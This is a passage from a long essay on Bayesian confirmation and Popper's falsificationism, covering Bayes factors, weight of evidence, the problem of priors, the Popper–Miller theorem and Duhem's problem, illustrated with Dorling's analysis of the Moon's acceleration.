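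### Sharp predictions

In a hypothetical example from Arbital, Galileo and Aristotle drop a ball from a 45-metre tower and time its fall with a stopwatch that shows only whole seconds. Aristotle gives each reading from 0 to 4 a probability of 0.2. Galileo has calculated that the fall takes just over three seconds, so he gives a reading of 3 a probability of 0.9 and a reading of 4 a probability of 0.05.

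If the watch shows 3, the Bayes factor is 0.9/0.2, or 4.5 to 1 in favour of Galileo's theory. If it shows 4, the factor is 0.05/0.2, or 4 to 1 against it. Galileo's theory can gain more support than Aristotle's because it makes a riskier prediction. The probabilities a theory gives to all possible readings must add up to 1, so raising one means lowering others. A theory that fits every reading equally well can therefore never gain much support from any of them.

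Galileo could make an even bolder prediction, giving a reading of 3 a probability of 0.99 and each of the others 0.0025. A reading of 3 would then count 4.95 to 1 in his favor, barely more than before, but a reading of 4 would count 80 to 1 against him. Because Aristotle gave a reading of 3 a probability of 0.2, it can never count more than 5 to 1 in Galileo's favor on this watch, while there is no limit to how strongly a failed prediction can count against him.

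A more precise watch would help Galileo more than extra confidence would. If it showed tenths of a second, Aristotle would have to spread his probability over fifty readings, with 0.02 on each. Galileo could then put only 0.5 on the correct tenth and still gain 25 to 1. This gives a Bayesian reason for Popper's high opinion of Millikan's exact value for the electron's charge. It also shows why adjustable parameters put a theory at a disadvantage, since they spread its probability over many results.

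### A failure that raises a theory's probability

A Bayes factor compares two likelihoods, so a theory can do badly and still gain if its rival did worse. Skillful Reasoning's *Surprising Implications of Bayesianism* gives a case with two hypotheses, each with a prior of 0.5. The first gives a certain event a probability of 0.8 and the second gives it 0.9. The event does not happen. Both predictions have failed, but the likelihoods of this failure are 0.2 and 0.1, so the first hypothesis rises to

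$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = \frac{2}{3}$$

If the event had happened, the first hypothesis would have fallen to about 0.47, even though it predicted the event with 80 percent confidence.

A failed prediction therefore disconfirms a theory, in the sense of lowering its probability, only if the failure was less likely under the theory than under the alternatives taken together. If the theory ruled the result out completely, its probability falls to zero. This case, strict refutation, needs no comparison because no alternative can give the result a likelihood below zero.

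Strevens points out that a very inaccurate hypothesis can end up almost certain if its competitors are even less accurate. For example, someone who considers only "half of all ravens are black" and "no ravens are black" will become certain of the first after seeing one black raven, and will stay certain after seeing a thousand more. Her arithmetic is correct, but she should have kept some probability for other hypotheses, and it is hard to say what likelihoods they should have.

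### Weight of evidence

During the Second World War, the mathematician Alan Turing and his colleagues at Bletchley Park used Bayes factors to break German ciphers. Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*, recalls that Turing, whose main statistical assistant he was in 1941, gave names to the units of evidence. They recorded evidence on sheets printed in the town of Banbury, so the unit became the *ban*, and a tenth of it the *deciban*. In decibans, Good's *weight of evidence* is

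$$W = 10 \log_{10} \frac{P(F \mid T)}{P(F \mid \text{not-}T)}$$

The weight of evidence adds to the logarithm of the prior odds. The chemist begins at +3.7 decibans. A success adds 3.8 and a failure takes away 10.8, so it takes nearly three successes to make up for one failure. Two independent failures would leave her at −17.9. A strict refutation would have a weight of minus infinity, which no finite number of ordinary failures can add up to.

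Good thinks that one deciban, a Bayes factor of about 5/4, is roughly the smallest weight of evidence that people can perceive. He also argues against measuring evidence by how much the probability changes. A rise from 0.5 to 0.75 is the same size as a rise from 0.75 to 1, but the first needs only a Bayes factor of 3, while the second needs conclusive evidence. Strevens reports that most Bayesians use whichever measure suits their purpose.

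Turing also used weights to judge a procedure before running it. The chemist's test will add about 3 decibans on average if her theory is true and subtract about 5 if the theory is false. A test with larger averages is better, so she can compare experiments before choosing one. These averages partly measure how severe a test is, though Popper gave no such formula in the rules described above.

Good was unimpressed by Popper's discovery that degree of corroboration cannot be a probability. He says that a dozen British cryptanalysts had taken this for granted eighteen years earlier, and that weight of evidence meets Popper's requirements for corroboration. Good is right that a weight of evidence is not a probability. But the cryptanalysts at Bletchley used it to turn prior odds into posterior odds, and Popper did not want to use either.

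### Is Popper's rule a special case?

Yudkowsky says in *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes's Theorem* that Popper's view that theories can be "definitely falsified, but never definitely confirmed" is a special case of the Bayesian rules. A theory that makes a definite prediction can give a tiny probability to any result that contradicts it. If the theory gives the observed result a probability of 0.0001 percent and the alternatives give it 1 percent, the odds on the theory fall by a factor of 10,000. A success would be as decisive only if we knew that the result was almost impossible if the theory was false. Yudkowsky argues that we can't know this because we can't survey every possible alternative. Arbital also advises scientists to treat disconfirmation as stronger than confirmation.

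Popper's modus tollens is the special case of Bayes' theorem in which the likelihood is zero, meaning that the theory gives the observed result no chance of occurring. The theorem also explains why Popper was right to value theories that make risky predictions.

Yudkowsky's claim that falsification is much stronger than confirmation does not hold in general. Suppose a theory gives some strange event a probability of 0.3, and the alternatives together give it 0.001. If the event happens, the odds on the theory rise by a factor of 300. If it doesn't, they fall only to about 0.7 of their previous value. A failed prediction lowers the odds most when the theory gave the event a high probability, while a successful one raises them most when the alternatives gave it a low probability.

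The claim also leaves out Popper's long-standing denial that evidence can inductively support a theory, which Easwaran (2011) notes in *Bayesianism II*. On Popper's view, nothing could justify the chemist's increase in confidence from 0.7 to 0.85. Yudkowsky accepts this difference and says that Popper was wrong about confirmation. He may be right, but the disagreement makes Popper's philosophy a rival to Bayesianism, even though the two share one inference.

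Falsification in Popper's sense is also a decision, whereas Bayes' theorem only gives the chemist a probability for the theory, 0.16. According to Strevens, the conventional Bayesian view is that she does not then have to decide whether to accept or reject the theory, because her probabilities already express everything relevant. Popper's rules cover matters that the calculation takes as given, such as whether other people can reproduce the effect and whether a defender of the theory has quietly changed what "magnetic" means. Although the theorem does not include these rules, a Bayesian could adopt most of them and give her own reasons for doing so.

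### Where the priors come from

The chemist had no particular basis for the starting probability of 0.7. If scientists can choose any starting probability, it is unclear why anyone else should care about the probability they end up with. Titelbaum (2024) writes that critics usually cite this problem as the most important objection to Bayesian confirmation. For a long time, it seemed to justify the dominance of frequentist statistics, which does not assign probabilities to hypotheses.

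Strevens shows that scientists who agree on what every hypothesis predicts can still disagree about whether a result counts for or against one of them. Two scientists might both assign a prior of 0.5 to the theory in the earlier example, under which the failure had a likelihood of 0.2. One takes seriously only a rival under which the likelihood was 0.1, so her belief in the theory rises to 2/3. The other takes seriously only a rival under which it was 0.6, so his belief falls to 1/4.

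One reply is to try many priors and see whether the conclusion changes. For the chemist's experiment, with the Bayes factors held fixed and the failures independent:

| Prior | After a success | After one failure | After two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.007 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.016 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| 0.99 | 0.996 | 0.89 | 0.41 |

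After one failure, anyone whose prior was below about 0.92 should think the theory more likely false than true. After two failures, the same is true for anyone whose prior was below about 0.993. A conclusion that holds across such a wide range of priors depends little on personal opinion. This reply is good but incomplete, because the table assumes that everyone accepts the factor of 1/12. The 0.6 in that factor is an average over the rival theories, weighted by how plausible each one seemed, so it also depends on prior opinions.

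Bayesians also reply that opinions converge as evidence accumulates. In Strevens's version, scientists agree on the likelihoods because each hypothesis states how probable the evidence is. With enough evidence, a false hypothesis does so much worse than the true one that, with very high probability, even large differences in priors stop mattering. If a scientist starts with odds of a million to one in favor of a false theory, and each independent failed prediction divides those odds by 12, she needs six failures before she thinks the theory more likely false than true.

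This result has several conditions, some of them hard to meet. Everyone must give the true hypothesis a prior probability above zero. The hypotheses must predict different things, since no evidence can distinguish between two that always agree. Auxiliary assumptions make this condition harder to meet, because a false theory with suitable assumptions may predict the same results as a true one. Someone must also have already thought of the true hypothesis. And for any fixed amount of evidence, a sufficiently extreme prior can outweigh it.

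If people assign different likelihoods, the same evidence can move their beliefs further apart. Strevens imagines one person who thinks a benevolent God would make life on earth a paradise, and another who thinks such a God would make it a grim test of faith. Each new catastrophe lowers the first person's belief in a benevolent God and raises the second's. Some convergence theorems apply even when likelihoods differ, but they assume that for any two hypotheses some possible observation would contradict one and follow from the other. These theorems establish that each person should be confident of reaching the truth. In *Objectivity and Bias*, Belot treats this confidence as a flaw in Bayesianism, arguing that Bayesians can't be humble about their chances even on problems where no method can guarantee success.

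Other Bayesians try to restrict the priors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* distinguishes subjective Bayesians, who permit any coherent prior, from objective Bayesians, who also want it to be free from bias. Roughly, objective Bayesians spread belief evenly over the possibilities unless there is a reason not to, though they disagree about which possibilities to use. Arbital's Aristotle penalises complicated theories instead. He starts Galileo's law at about a million to one against and asks for nine more successes like the first. Lin (2025), in *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?*, suggests first asking what scientists should believe after seeing various evidence, then choosing priors that lead to those beliefs.

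Colin Howson accepted that priors are subjective. As Strevens reports his view, priors are like the premises of a deductive argument, in that logic determines what follows from the premises but does not supply them. This view is consistent, but many people had hoped for more from a theory of evidence. The chemist can show a colleague who shares her prior and her likelihoods that he should now believe her theory to degree 0.16. But if he started with a prior of 0.99, she cannot use Bayes' theorem to show that his prior was wrong.

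## Popper's arguments against giving theories a probability

Bayes' theorem requires a prior, and Bayesians disagree about how to choose one. Popper thought that scientists should not treat a theory as more or less probable, before or after seeing the evidence. If he was right, it makes no sense to ask how much a failed prediction should lower a theory's probability.

Popper argued early on against Hans Reichenbach, who hoped to reduce the probability of a hypothesis to a frequency. Popper objected that if this frequency is the proportion of observations that agree with the hypothesis, then a law that every second observation refutes has a probability of 1/2 instead of 0. This is a good objection to Reichenbach, but it doesn't apply to the chemist's 0.7, which measured how strongly she believed her theory, not how often it had succeeded. Three other arguments apply to degrees of belief as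 well.

### Bold theories are improbable

The first argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Scientists look for theories that say a great deal, because they can test such theories severely.
2. The more a theory says, the less probable it is, whatever the evidence.
3. So scientists are not looking for probable theories, and corroboration, which favours theories that say more, is not a probability.

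To support the second premise, Popper compares "all planets move in circles" with "all planets move in ellipses". A circle is a special case of an ellipse, so if the first claim is true, the second must be true too. The first therefore can't be more probable than the second. It is also easier to refute, since an elliptical orbit that isn't circular would contradict it but not the second claim. Popper concluded that anyone who values high probability should say very little, and preferably nothing. Fortune-tellers' predictions, for example, are highly probable because they are so vague that they can hardly fail.

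When one theory entails another, the second premise is a theorem, and no Bayesian disputes it. What they dispute is the conclusion, because a theory can start with a low probability and end with a high one. Suppose an astronomer gives a probability of 0.2 to a planet's orbit being a circle, 0.2 to its being an ellipse but not a circle, and 0.6 to its being neither. She then takes a series of sightings, and they all lie very close to one circle. She puts the chance of this at 1 if the orbit is a circle, 0.1 if it is some other ellipse, and 0.05 if it is neither. Her posterior for the circle is

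$$\frac{0.2 \times 1}{0.2 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.2}{0.25} = 0.8$$

Her probability for an ellipse of any kind, circles included, rises from 0.4 to 0.88. The circle is still less probable, as Popper says it must be, but its probability has risen by 0.6 and the ellipse's by only 0.48. If confirmation means a change in probability, the circle, which is the bolder claim, has been confirmed more.

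Popper could still ask why the astronomer should care about the circle when the ellipse has a higher probability, 0.88. She wants her theory to be informative as well as true, and a probability measures only its chance of being true. These aims can conflict, but it is reasonable to have both, just as people want large houses and low prices. Popper's argument therefore refutes the view that science aims only at high probability, but a Bayesian doesn't have to hold that view.

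The same example applies to Popper's disagreement with Harold Jeffreys and Dorothy Wrinch, who proposed in 1921 that simpler laws, meaning those with fewer adjustable parameters, should get higher priors. Popper objected that this contradicts the probability calculus, because a circle has fewer parameters than an ellipse but cannot be more probable, since every circle is an ellipse. But a circle can be as probable as a non-circular ellipse, as it was for the astronomer, or more probable. Popper replied that many more possible observations are compatible with the non-circular ellipses. That matters only if each possibility must get an equal share of the probability, which the calculus doesn't require.

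This first argument concerns how much credit a theory deserves when its predictions succeed. When a prediction fails, Popper and the Bayesians agree that the bolder theory was at greater risk of refutation. If the planet's positions fit an ellipse but no circle, the probability that the orbit is circular falls to zero and the elliptical hypothesis survives.

### Universal laws in an infinite universe

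The second argument, from an appendix Popper added in 1959, would be a much more serious objection if it worked. We can illustrate it with the law that all ravens are black, supposing that there are infinitely many ravens.

1. The law entails, for each raven, the claim that this raven is black.
2. Before any evidence, each of these claims has the same probability $p$, which is less than 1.
3. Before any evidence, the claims are independent, so that the colour of one raven tells us nothing about the colour of another.
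4. So the probability that the first $n$ ravens are all black is $p^n$, which shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, and the law has probability zero.
5. No evidence can raise a probability of zero.

Even if $p$ is 0.99, the probability that a thousand ravens are all black is only about 0.00004.

If this argument works, a failed prediction cannot lower a law's probability, because that probability is already zero. A law that has failed a test would have the same probability as one that has passed every test. Popper saw that even a self-contradiction would have probability zero, so he proposed a "fine structure" of probability. This would let us say that "all planets move in circles" has more content than "all planets move in ellipses", although both have probability zero.

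The third premise is the weak one. Imagine someone who gives a probability of 0.1 to all ravens being black, and 0.9 to each raven's having an independent one-half chance of being black. Her beliefs obey every axiom of probability, and for her the law starts at 0.1 however many ravens there are. After ten black ravens it stands at

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9 \times (1/2)^{10}} \approx 0.99$$

She does not treat the claims about individual ravens as independent. She gives the second raven a 0.55 probability of being black before she sees the first, and 0.59 after she sees that the first is black. The zero therefore comes from Popper's choice of measure, the way he spreads probability over the possibilities. Colin Howson made this criticism in the 1970s, and the logician Jaakko Hintikka had already constructed systems in which laws about an infinite domain start with a probability above zero.

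Popper defended independence by arguing that one raven's colour can bear on another's only if something like a causal connection links them, and that such a connection is a hypothesis about the world, which has no place in pure logic. He may be right about pure logic, but independence is a strong assumption too. Someone who holds it and has seen a million black ravens is no more confident about the next one than she was about the first. A subjective Bayesian can reject independence, because she never claimed to get her prior from logic alone. Popper accepted this consequence of independence, but replied that we learn from experience in another way, because a law can become better corroborated while its probability stays at zero. Salmon's complaint applies again here, since corroboration, as Popper defined it, is no guide to the next raven.

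Popper also tried to refute the view that a law can have a prior probability above zero. Jeffreys had shown that if such a law entails a series of observations, the probability of the next observation must approach 1 as the earlier ones come true. Popper applied this to tosses of a penny. Whatever the results so far, we can construct a mathematical law that entails them all and predicts heads next, and another that entails them all and predicts tails. If both laws had prior probabilities above zero, he argued, heads and tails would both end up nearly certain.

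This argument fails because only one fixed law can agree with every toss of the penny, and the rival that departs from it at the next toss must be a different law each time. These rivals all contradict one another, so their priors cannot add up to more than 1 and must shrink towards zero as the series goes on. The later rivals therefore have priors too low for their predictions to become probable.

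The penny does bring back the problem of Salmon's balloons, this time for the Bayesian. Popper says that people who expect the next thing to be red because the previous ones were red believe in "the magic of human language", since we could invent a word that fits the same things and implies that the next one will be green. To expect red, a Bayesian has to give the law about red a higher prior than the law about the invented word. Most people would agree with her, but the higher prior doesn't follow from Bayes' theorem.

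### Laws over a limited domain

Popper's second argument that a universal theory has zero probability does not assume independence. It follows Pierre-Simon Laplace, who treated every possible long-run frequency of sunrises as equally likely. On this assumption, the probability that the sun rises on each of the first $n$ days is $1/(n+1)$, which also shrinks to zero, though far more slowly. Lee and Pawitan (2020), in *Popper's falsification and corroboration from the statistical perspectives*, apply this to a world about 6,000 years old, where the sun has risen on all 2,190,000 days. The probability that it will rise the next day is then 0.9999995. The philosopher C. D. Broad pointed out in 1918 that, on the same assumptions, the probability that it will rise for ever is still zero.

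Few people who act on a theory need it to hold for ever. After 6,000 years of sunrises, Laplace's assumption gives a probability of about 0.86 that the sun will rise every day for the next thousand years. The philosopher Jon Dorling suggested that Bayesians could assess a theory over a limited domain like this. Rudolf Carnap, who accepted that universal laws have probability zero, went further. According to Popper, Carnap held that science could do without laws even when making predictions, though it was expedient to print them in textbooks. Popper replied that some scientists want to explain the world. This seems a fair objection to Carnap, but not to someone who believes in the law and gives a probability only to a part of it.

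Restricting a theory to a limited domain makes little difference when a prediction fails. A universal law entails the same claim about any limited domain, so it can never be more probable than the restricted claim. If a failure lowers the probability of "all ravens in Europe are black" to 0.05, then the probability of "all ravens are black" is 0.05 or lower. Support does not carry over in the same way, because the restricted claim can become nearly certain while the law remains improbable. Many theories are also limited to begin with, such as the one Davis tested, which was about one star.

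Even if Popper is right that universal theories have probability zero, Bayes factors can still compare two stated theories, because the evidence still has a likelihood under each. Popper's own probability calculus, unlike the usual one, also allows probabilities conditional on a statement with probability zero. An astronomer could use it to assign a probability to one law, given that either it or a particular rival is true, and then update on a failed prediction in the ordinary way.

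### Measuring support without probability

The statisticians Lee and Pawitan think Popper was right that corroboration is not a probability, and they propose measuring it with two existing statistical tools. Let $\theta$ be the proportion of ravens that are black, so that the law says $\theta = 1$. The first tool is the likelihood of each value of $\theta$, which is the probability of the observations given that value. A single white raven makes the likelihood of $\theta = 1$ zero and so falsifies the law. A single black raven makes it 1, but values of $\theta$ just below 1 have a likelihood almost as high.

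The second tool is the *confidence interval*, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value a fixed percentage of the time. If ten ravens are all black, the 95 percent interval for $\theta$ runs from 0.69 to 1, and the 99 percent interval from 0.59 to 1. With a thousand ravens, all black, the 95 percent interval narrows to between 0.996 and 1. The 95 percent is how often the method captures the true value, not the probability that this particular interval contains it, so Lee and Pawitan regard the measure as acceptable to a follower of Popper.

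The intervals do capture something Popper wanted, since any raven could refute the law and the law's standing improves with each one that doesn't. But an interval from 0.996 to 1 supports "nearly all ravens are black" just as well as it supports the law. It also depends only on the number of ravens, while Popper gave later successes of the same kind less and less weight. Lee and Pawitan also claim that an extended form of likelihood can justify complete confidence in a general law from finite evidence, which Popper would very likely have rejected.

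### The Popper–Miller theorem

Popper and Miller (1983) published the third argument in Nature, in *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability*. They accept that evidence can raise a theory's probability, but aim to show that the increase is never inductive.

Let $h$ be a hypothesis and $e$ some evidence. Then $h$ is logically equivalent to the conjunction of two weaker statements:

$$(h \text{ or } e) \quad\text{and}\quad (h \text{ or not-}e)$$

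To check this, suppose both are true. If $e$ is true, $h$ follows from the second statement, and if $e$ is false, $h$ follows from the first. At least one of the two statements is always true, so their probabilities add up to $1 + P(h)$, both before and after we learn $e$. The change in the probability of $h$ is therefore the sum of the changes in the probabilities of the two statements.

The first part follows from $e$, so its probability rises to 1 and can't fall. The second part is false only when $e$ is true and $h$ is false, so before the evidence its probability is $1 - P(e)\,(1 - P(h \mid e))$. Once we know $e$, it is true exactly when $h$ is, so its probability becomes $P(h \mid e)$. The change is

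$$P(h \mid e) - 1 + P(e)\,(1 - P(h \mid e)) = -(1 - P(h \mid e))(1 - P(e))$$

Neither bracket can be negative, so the change is never positive. In the chemist's experiment, where $e$ is the successful result, the probability of the first part rises by 0.18 and that of the second falls by 0.033, so the theory's probability rises by about 0.147.

Popper and Miller take the second part to be everything in $h$ that goes beyond $e$. Since $e$ always lowers the probability of this part or leaves it unchanged, they conclude that "all probabilistic support is purely deductive", meaning that evidence supports only what it already entails. They thought this was completely devastating to the idea that probability can serve as a logic of induction.

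The mathematics is correct, and nearly all the critics attack the description of the second part, as Richard Jeffrey did in Nature the following year. The raven example shows why the description is wrong. Let $h$ be "all ravens are black" and $e$ be "the first raven is black". The claim that the second raven is black follows from $h$ and goes beyond $e$. But it doesn't follow from "$h$ or not-$e$", which would be true if the first two ravens were both white. It follows only from that part and $e$ together. And for the person who gave the law a prior of 0.1, $e$ *raises* the probability that the second raven is black from 0.55 to 0.59.

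Intellectual Mathematics' *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction* describes how Popper and Miller answered such examples in 1987. They accepted the facts but replied that the examples do not show positive support without some shared deductive content. That is true here, since the claims about the first and second ravens both entail that at least one of the two is black. But, as the essay points out, this is a different thesis from the one being criticized. The essay also quotes Howson and Allan Franklin's 1994 verdict that philosophers had "almost uniformly rejected" Popper and Miller's claim about what goes beyond the evidence.

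I. J. Good found it suspicious that some "part" of $h$ follows from $e$ whatever $h$ says, even if $e$ refutes $h$. In the chemist's failed test, finding that the sample is not magnetic raises the probability of "the theory is true or the sample is not magnetic" by 0.12, so her theory apparently receives deductive support from its own failure. Intellectual Mathematics defends Popper and Miller on this point, because evidence against a theory can support part of it. For example, evidence that space is curved refutes Euclid's geometry as a whole but is compatible with the axioms other than the one about parallel lines. This is a fair defence, though the part of the chemist's theory that gained support is of little use to her.

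Michael Redhead, in *On the impossibility of inductive probability*, connected the theorem with a known oddity of measuring support by change in probability. Evidence can support a hypothesis and also count against something the hypothesis entails. *The Popper-Miller theorem is the Bayesian transitivity paradox* (2022) argues that the theorem is merely this oddity rearranged. If support for the two parts must add up to support for $h$, and the part that follows from $e$ must get at least as much support as $h$, then by simple arithmetic the other part cannot get positive support on any measure. Popper and Miller were therefore asking for something impossible when they challenged their critics to find a better division that met their requirements.

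Ellery Eells (1988), in *On the Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability*, accepted Popper and Miller's division of the hypothesis into two parts but disputed that the support for the first part, "$h$ or $e$", is purely deductive. He gave two numerical cases with the same logical relations. In both, the evidence lowers the probability of the second part by 0.2. In one case it raises the probability of the first part by 0.3, so it supports the hypothesis overall. In the other it raises it by only 0.1, so it counts against the hypothesis. Deduction can't explain the difference, because the deductive relations are the same in both cases and entailment doesn't come in degrees. The size of the increase depends on how probable "$h$ or $e$" was beforehand. I think this is the most damaging reply, because it works even if Popper and Miller are right about which part of the hypothesis goes beyond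 the evidence.

Popper restated the case with further proofs in *The Non-existence of Probabilistic Inductive Support* because "some knowledgeable people remained unconvinced". The theorem concerns only positive support. As Eells notes, Popper and Miller allowed that *countersupport*, their word for disconfirmation, might be inductive. After the chemist's failed test, the probability of the second part of her theory falls by 0.66 and that of the first rises by 0.12. These changes add up to a drop of 0.54, the same as the drop calculated earlier with Bayes' theorem.

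### The dispute since then

Few Bayesians now spend much time on these arguments. Section 5.2.2 of *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* rejects Popper in a few paragraphs, arguing that evidence commonly changes rational confidence without proving or refuting anything. It does not discuss the theorem or the zero-probability argument. The section also concedes that scientists' models are usually provisional approximations, so a high posterior may show only that a model is the closest of those considered, not that it is true.

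Norton rejects both Popper's deductivism and the assumption that induction follows universal formal rules. He thinks Popper responded to Hume more rigorously than Reichenbach or Bertrand Russell, who accepted that induction had no justification but looked for ways to keep it. But he considers science thoroughly inductive, and thinks the problem of justifying induction disappears if we stop looking for one rule that covers every case. The ravens example fits this view quite well, because whether one raven's colour is evidence about another's seems to depend on facts about birds that neither Popper's assumption of independence nor a general formula can supply.

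Defenders of Popper's philosophy, which they call critical rationalism, usually refuse to justify it. David Miller and Jonathan Lieberson debated this refusal in letters in The New York Review of Books. Miller had called it "utterly pointless" to ask falsificationists to justify the method's success. Lieberson replied that he wanted reasons for adopting the method, not a proof that it works. Miller's position is consistent, but it gives an outsider no reason to adopt the method.

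The physicist David Deutsch has a newer objection, which does not depend on any theorem. In *Simple refutation of the ‘Bayesian’ philosophy of science*, he considers the theory that nuclear fusion powers the Sun. Its negation, that something else powers the Sun, explains nothing. If the quantity that science tries to increase were a probability, and the theory had $q$ of it, the negation would have $1 - q$, but the negation has none. Deutsch adds that quantum theory and relativity contradict each other, so their conjunction has probability zero, yet together they contain a great deal of understanding. He concludes that science tries to create explanatory power. *The Logic of Experimental Tests, Particularly of Everettian Quantum Theory* (2016) develops an account of testing, based on Popper's, that assigns no probabilities to theories.

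Deutsch is right that a probability doesn't measure how much a theory explains. But he is arguing against the claim that the *aim* of science is to raise our credence (degree of belief) in true theories, and a Bayesian can drop that claim and keep Bayes' theorem. The imaginary astronomer of 1968, whose confidence in the solar theory fell from 0.5 to 0.25 after Davis's result, shows that the two views are compatible. She thought the theory was wrong with probability 0.75, but "the theory is wrong" doesn't explain how the Sun shines, so she had good reason to keep working with the theory. Her 0.25 would still be useful in deciding whether to pay for a second detector.

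## Dividing the blame between a theory and its auxiliary assumptions

The imaginary astronomer of 1968 used a single number, 0.2, to cover every possible explanation of Davis's low count other than a false solar theory. With it she could work out how much to lower her belief in the theory, but not whether to suspect the argon extraction or the assumption that neutrinos keep their type. To work that out, she would have needed to give the auxiliary assumptions their own probabilities.

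### Duhem's claim and Quine's

Duhem set out the problem in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory*, first published in 1904–5. He argued, as Popper later accepted, that physicists can never test a hypothesis in isolation, only a whole group of hypotheses, and that when a prediction fails "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed".

Philosophers often call this the Duhem–Quine thesis, after Duhem and W. V. Quine, who cited Duhem in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951). The name is misleading because Quine claimed much more than Duhem did. Ariew (1984), in *The Duhem Thesis*, insists on separating the two theses, and Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, explains how they differ.

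Duhem made his claim only about physics. He thought that physiologists, and chemists in some branches of chemistry, could test hypotheses one at a time. Gillies agrees that the claim has a limit but doesn't think it follows the borders between sciences. Kepler's first law says that planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus. If enough accepted positions of a planet lie off any such ellipse, they refute the law without help from another law. Newton's first law says that a body keeps a constant velocity unless a force acts on it. No observation can contradict that law on its own, because we can always suppose that an undetected force is acting. Even Newton's whole theory implies nothing about the solar system until we add the masses of the planets and the assumption that no other forces matter.

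Quine applied his claim to every statement, including those of mathematics and logic, and wrote that "the unit of empirical significance is the whole of science". Gillies finds this hard to believe. The astronomers who calculated the orbit of Uranus from Newton's laws used many assumptions, but not that bees collect nectar to make honey, so an error in the predicted position gives no reason to reconsider that belief. Gillies agrees with Quine about mathematics, because Einstein explained Mercury's orbit by changing the geometry of space as well as the law of gravity. Geometry can therefore be part of the group of statements under test.

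Quine also wrote that "any statement can be held true come what may", if we make drastic enough changes elsewhere. Duhem would have agreed that logic permits this, but he thought that doing so could still be unreasonable. His example was the physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot, who defended the theory that light consists of particles by repeatedly adjusting its auxiliary assumptions. The theory predicted that light travels faster in water than in air, and in 1850 Léon Foucault showed that it travels more slowly in water. Biot then gave up the theory. Duhem said that logic had not forced him to, but that he would have lacked "good sense" if he had held out much longer.

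Duhem did not explain how good sense works. In *Duhem's problem revisited*, Dietrich and Honenberger (2018) examined his descriptions of it, which include impartiality, honesty and a feeling for simplicity. They concluded that, on any reading, good sense either does not determine what scientists should do or gives no reason to think that doing it leads to the truth. For example, an impartial scientist who knows only that one of two hypotheses is false might suspend judgment. Gillies adds that Duhem was a brilliant logician but rejected atoms, Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism and Einstein's relativity. Gillies suggests that Duhem saw the need for good sense because he lacked it as a physicist.

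### The Moon runs ahead

Some Bayesians hope to replace good sense with a calculation, and their standard example is the motion of the Moon. In the 1690s Edmond Halley compared ancient records of eclipses with modern ones and suspected that the Moon was gradually speeding up. Later astronomers measured the effect, but at first nobody could derive it from Newton's theory. In 1787 Laplace announced a derivation. The pull of the other planets is slowly making the Earth's orbit rounder, which slightly weakens the Sun's disturbance of the Moon and lets the Moon move faster. His figure agreed well with the observations.

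In 1853 the English astronomer John Couch Adams found that Laplace had left out part of the calculation of the Moon's acceleration. The full calculation gave only a little over half of the observed value. An apparent success for Newton's theory had become a failed prediction, although the observations had not changed. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, calls the episode an "almost perfect controlled experiment" for this reason.

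Astronomers had treated Laplace's success as a triumph for Newton. After several years of argument, they accepted Adams's mathematics, but they treated the failure as a minor embarrassment. They blamed the assumption that the Earth spins at a constant rate, which they had hardly mentioned until then. Tidal drag slows the Earth's rotation. Astronomers used that rotation as their clock, so a slowing Earth would make the Moon seem to speed up.

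Dorling argues that astronomers with reasonable opinions should have reacted just as they did. He says that after the work of Thomas Kuhn, Imre Lakatos and Paul Feyerabend on the history of science, many commentators had seen such episodes as dogmatism, with Newton's supporters taking credit when the numbers agreed and making an excuse when they didn't.

### Dorling's calculation

Let $T$ be the part of Newton's theory that Laplace and Adams used. Let $A$ be the auxiliary assumption that tidal friction, winds, the growth of mountains and other influences on the Earth's rotation together contribute no more than about 10 percent of the observed acceleration. Let $E$ be the observed acceleration. After Adams's correction, $T$ and $A$ together rule out $E$.

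Dorling tries to guess how a typical astronomer of the mid-nineteenth century would have bet. He gives $T$ a prior of 0.9 and $A$ a prior of 0.6, and treats them as independent, since whether the tides slow the Earth has little to do with whether Newton was right about gravity. He then needs the probability of $E$ in each of four cases:

| Case | Prior | Probability of $E$ | Prior × probability | Posterior |
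|---|---|---|---|---|
| $T$ true, $A$ true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $T$ true, $A$ false | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.018 | 0.897 |
| $T$ false, $A$ true | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.00006 | 0.003 |
| $T$ false, $A$ false | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.100 |

If $A$ is false, something is affecting the Earth's rotation, and nobody in 1853 knew how strongly. The apparent acceleration could have had either sign and a wide range of sizes, so Dorling assigns a probability of 1 in 20 to its falling within about 10 percent of the observed value. He uses the same figure whether or not $T$ is true, because the unknown influence would be much larger than any difference between the predictions of Newton's theory and those of its rivals.

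If $A$ is true and $T$ is false, some rival to Newton's theory has to explain the acceleration. Dorling thinks very few could. Most of the serious rivals had equations that work the same way forwards and backwards in time, so they did not predict a steady speeding-up either. A theory in which gravity takes time to travel would predict one, but Laplace had shown that for an appealing class of such theories the effect would be far too large unless gravity travelled enormously faster than light. Dorling therefore assigns 2 percent of the rivals' total probability, which includes rivals nobody had thought of, to those that would produce roughly the right effect. Multiplying this by the 1 in 20 chance of getting the size right gives 0.001 as the probability of the observed acceleration in this case.

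Dividing each product by the sum of all the products, 0.02006, gives the last column. The probability of Newton's theory falls from 0.9 to 0.897, and that of the auxiliary assumption from 0.6 to 0.003.

With $r$ for the share of the rivals' probability that belongs to rivals able to explain the result, here 0.02, Dorling's formulas for the new odds are

$$\text{new odds on } T = \frac{\text{old odds on } T}{1 + r \times \text{odds on } A}$$

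$$\text{new odds on } A = r \times P(\text{not-}T) \times \text{old odds on } A$$

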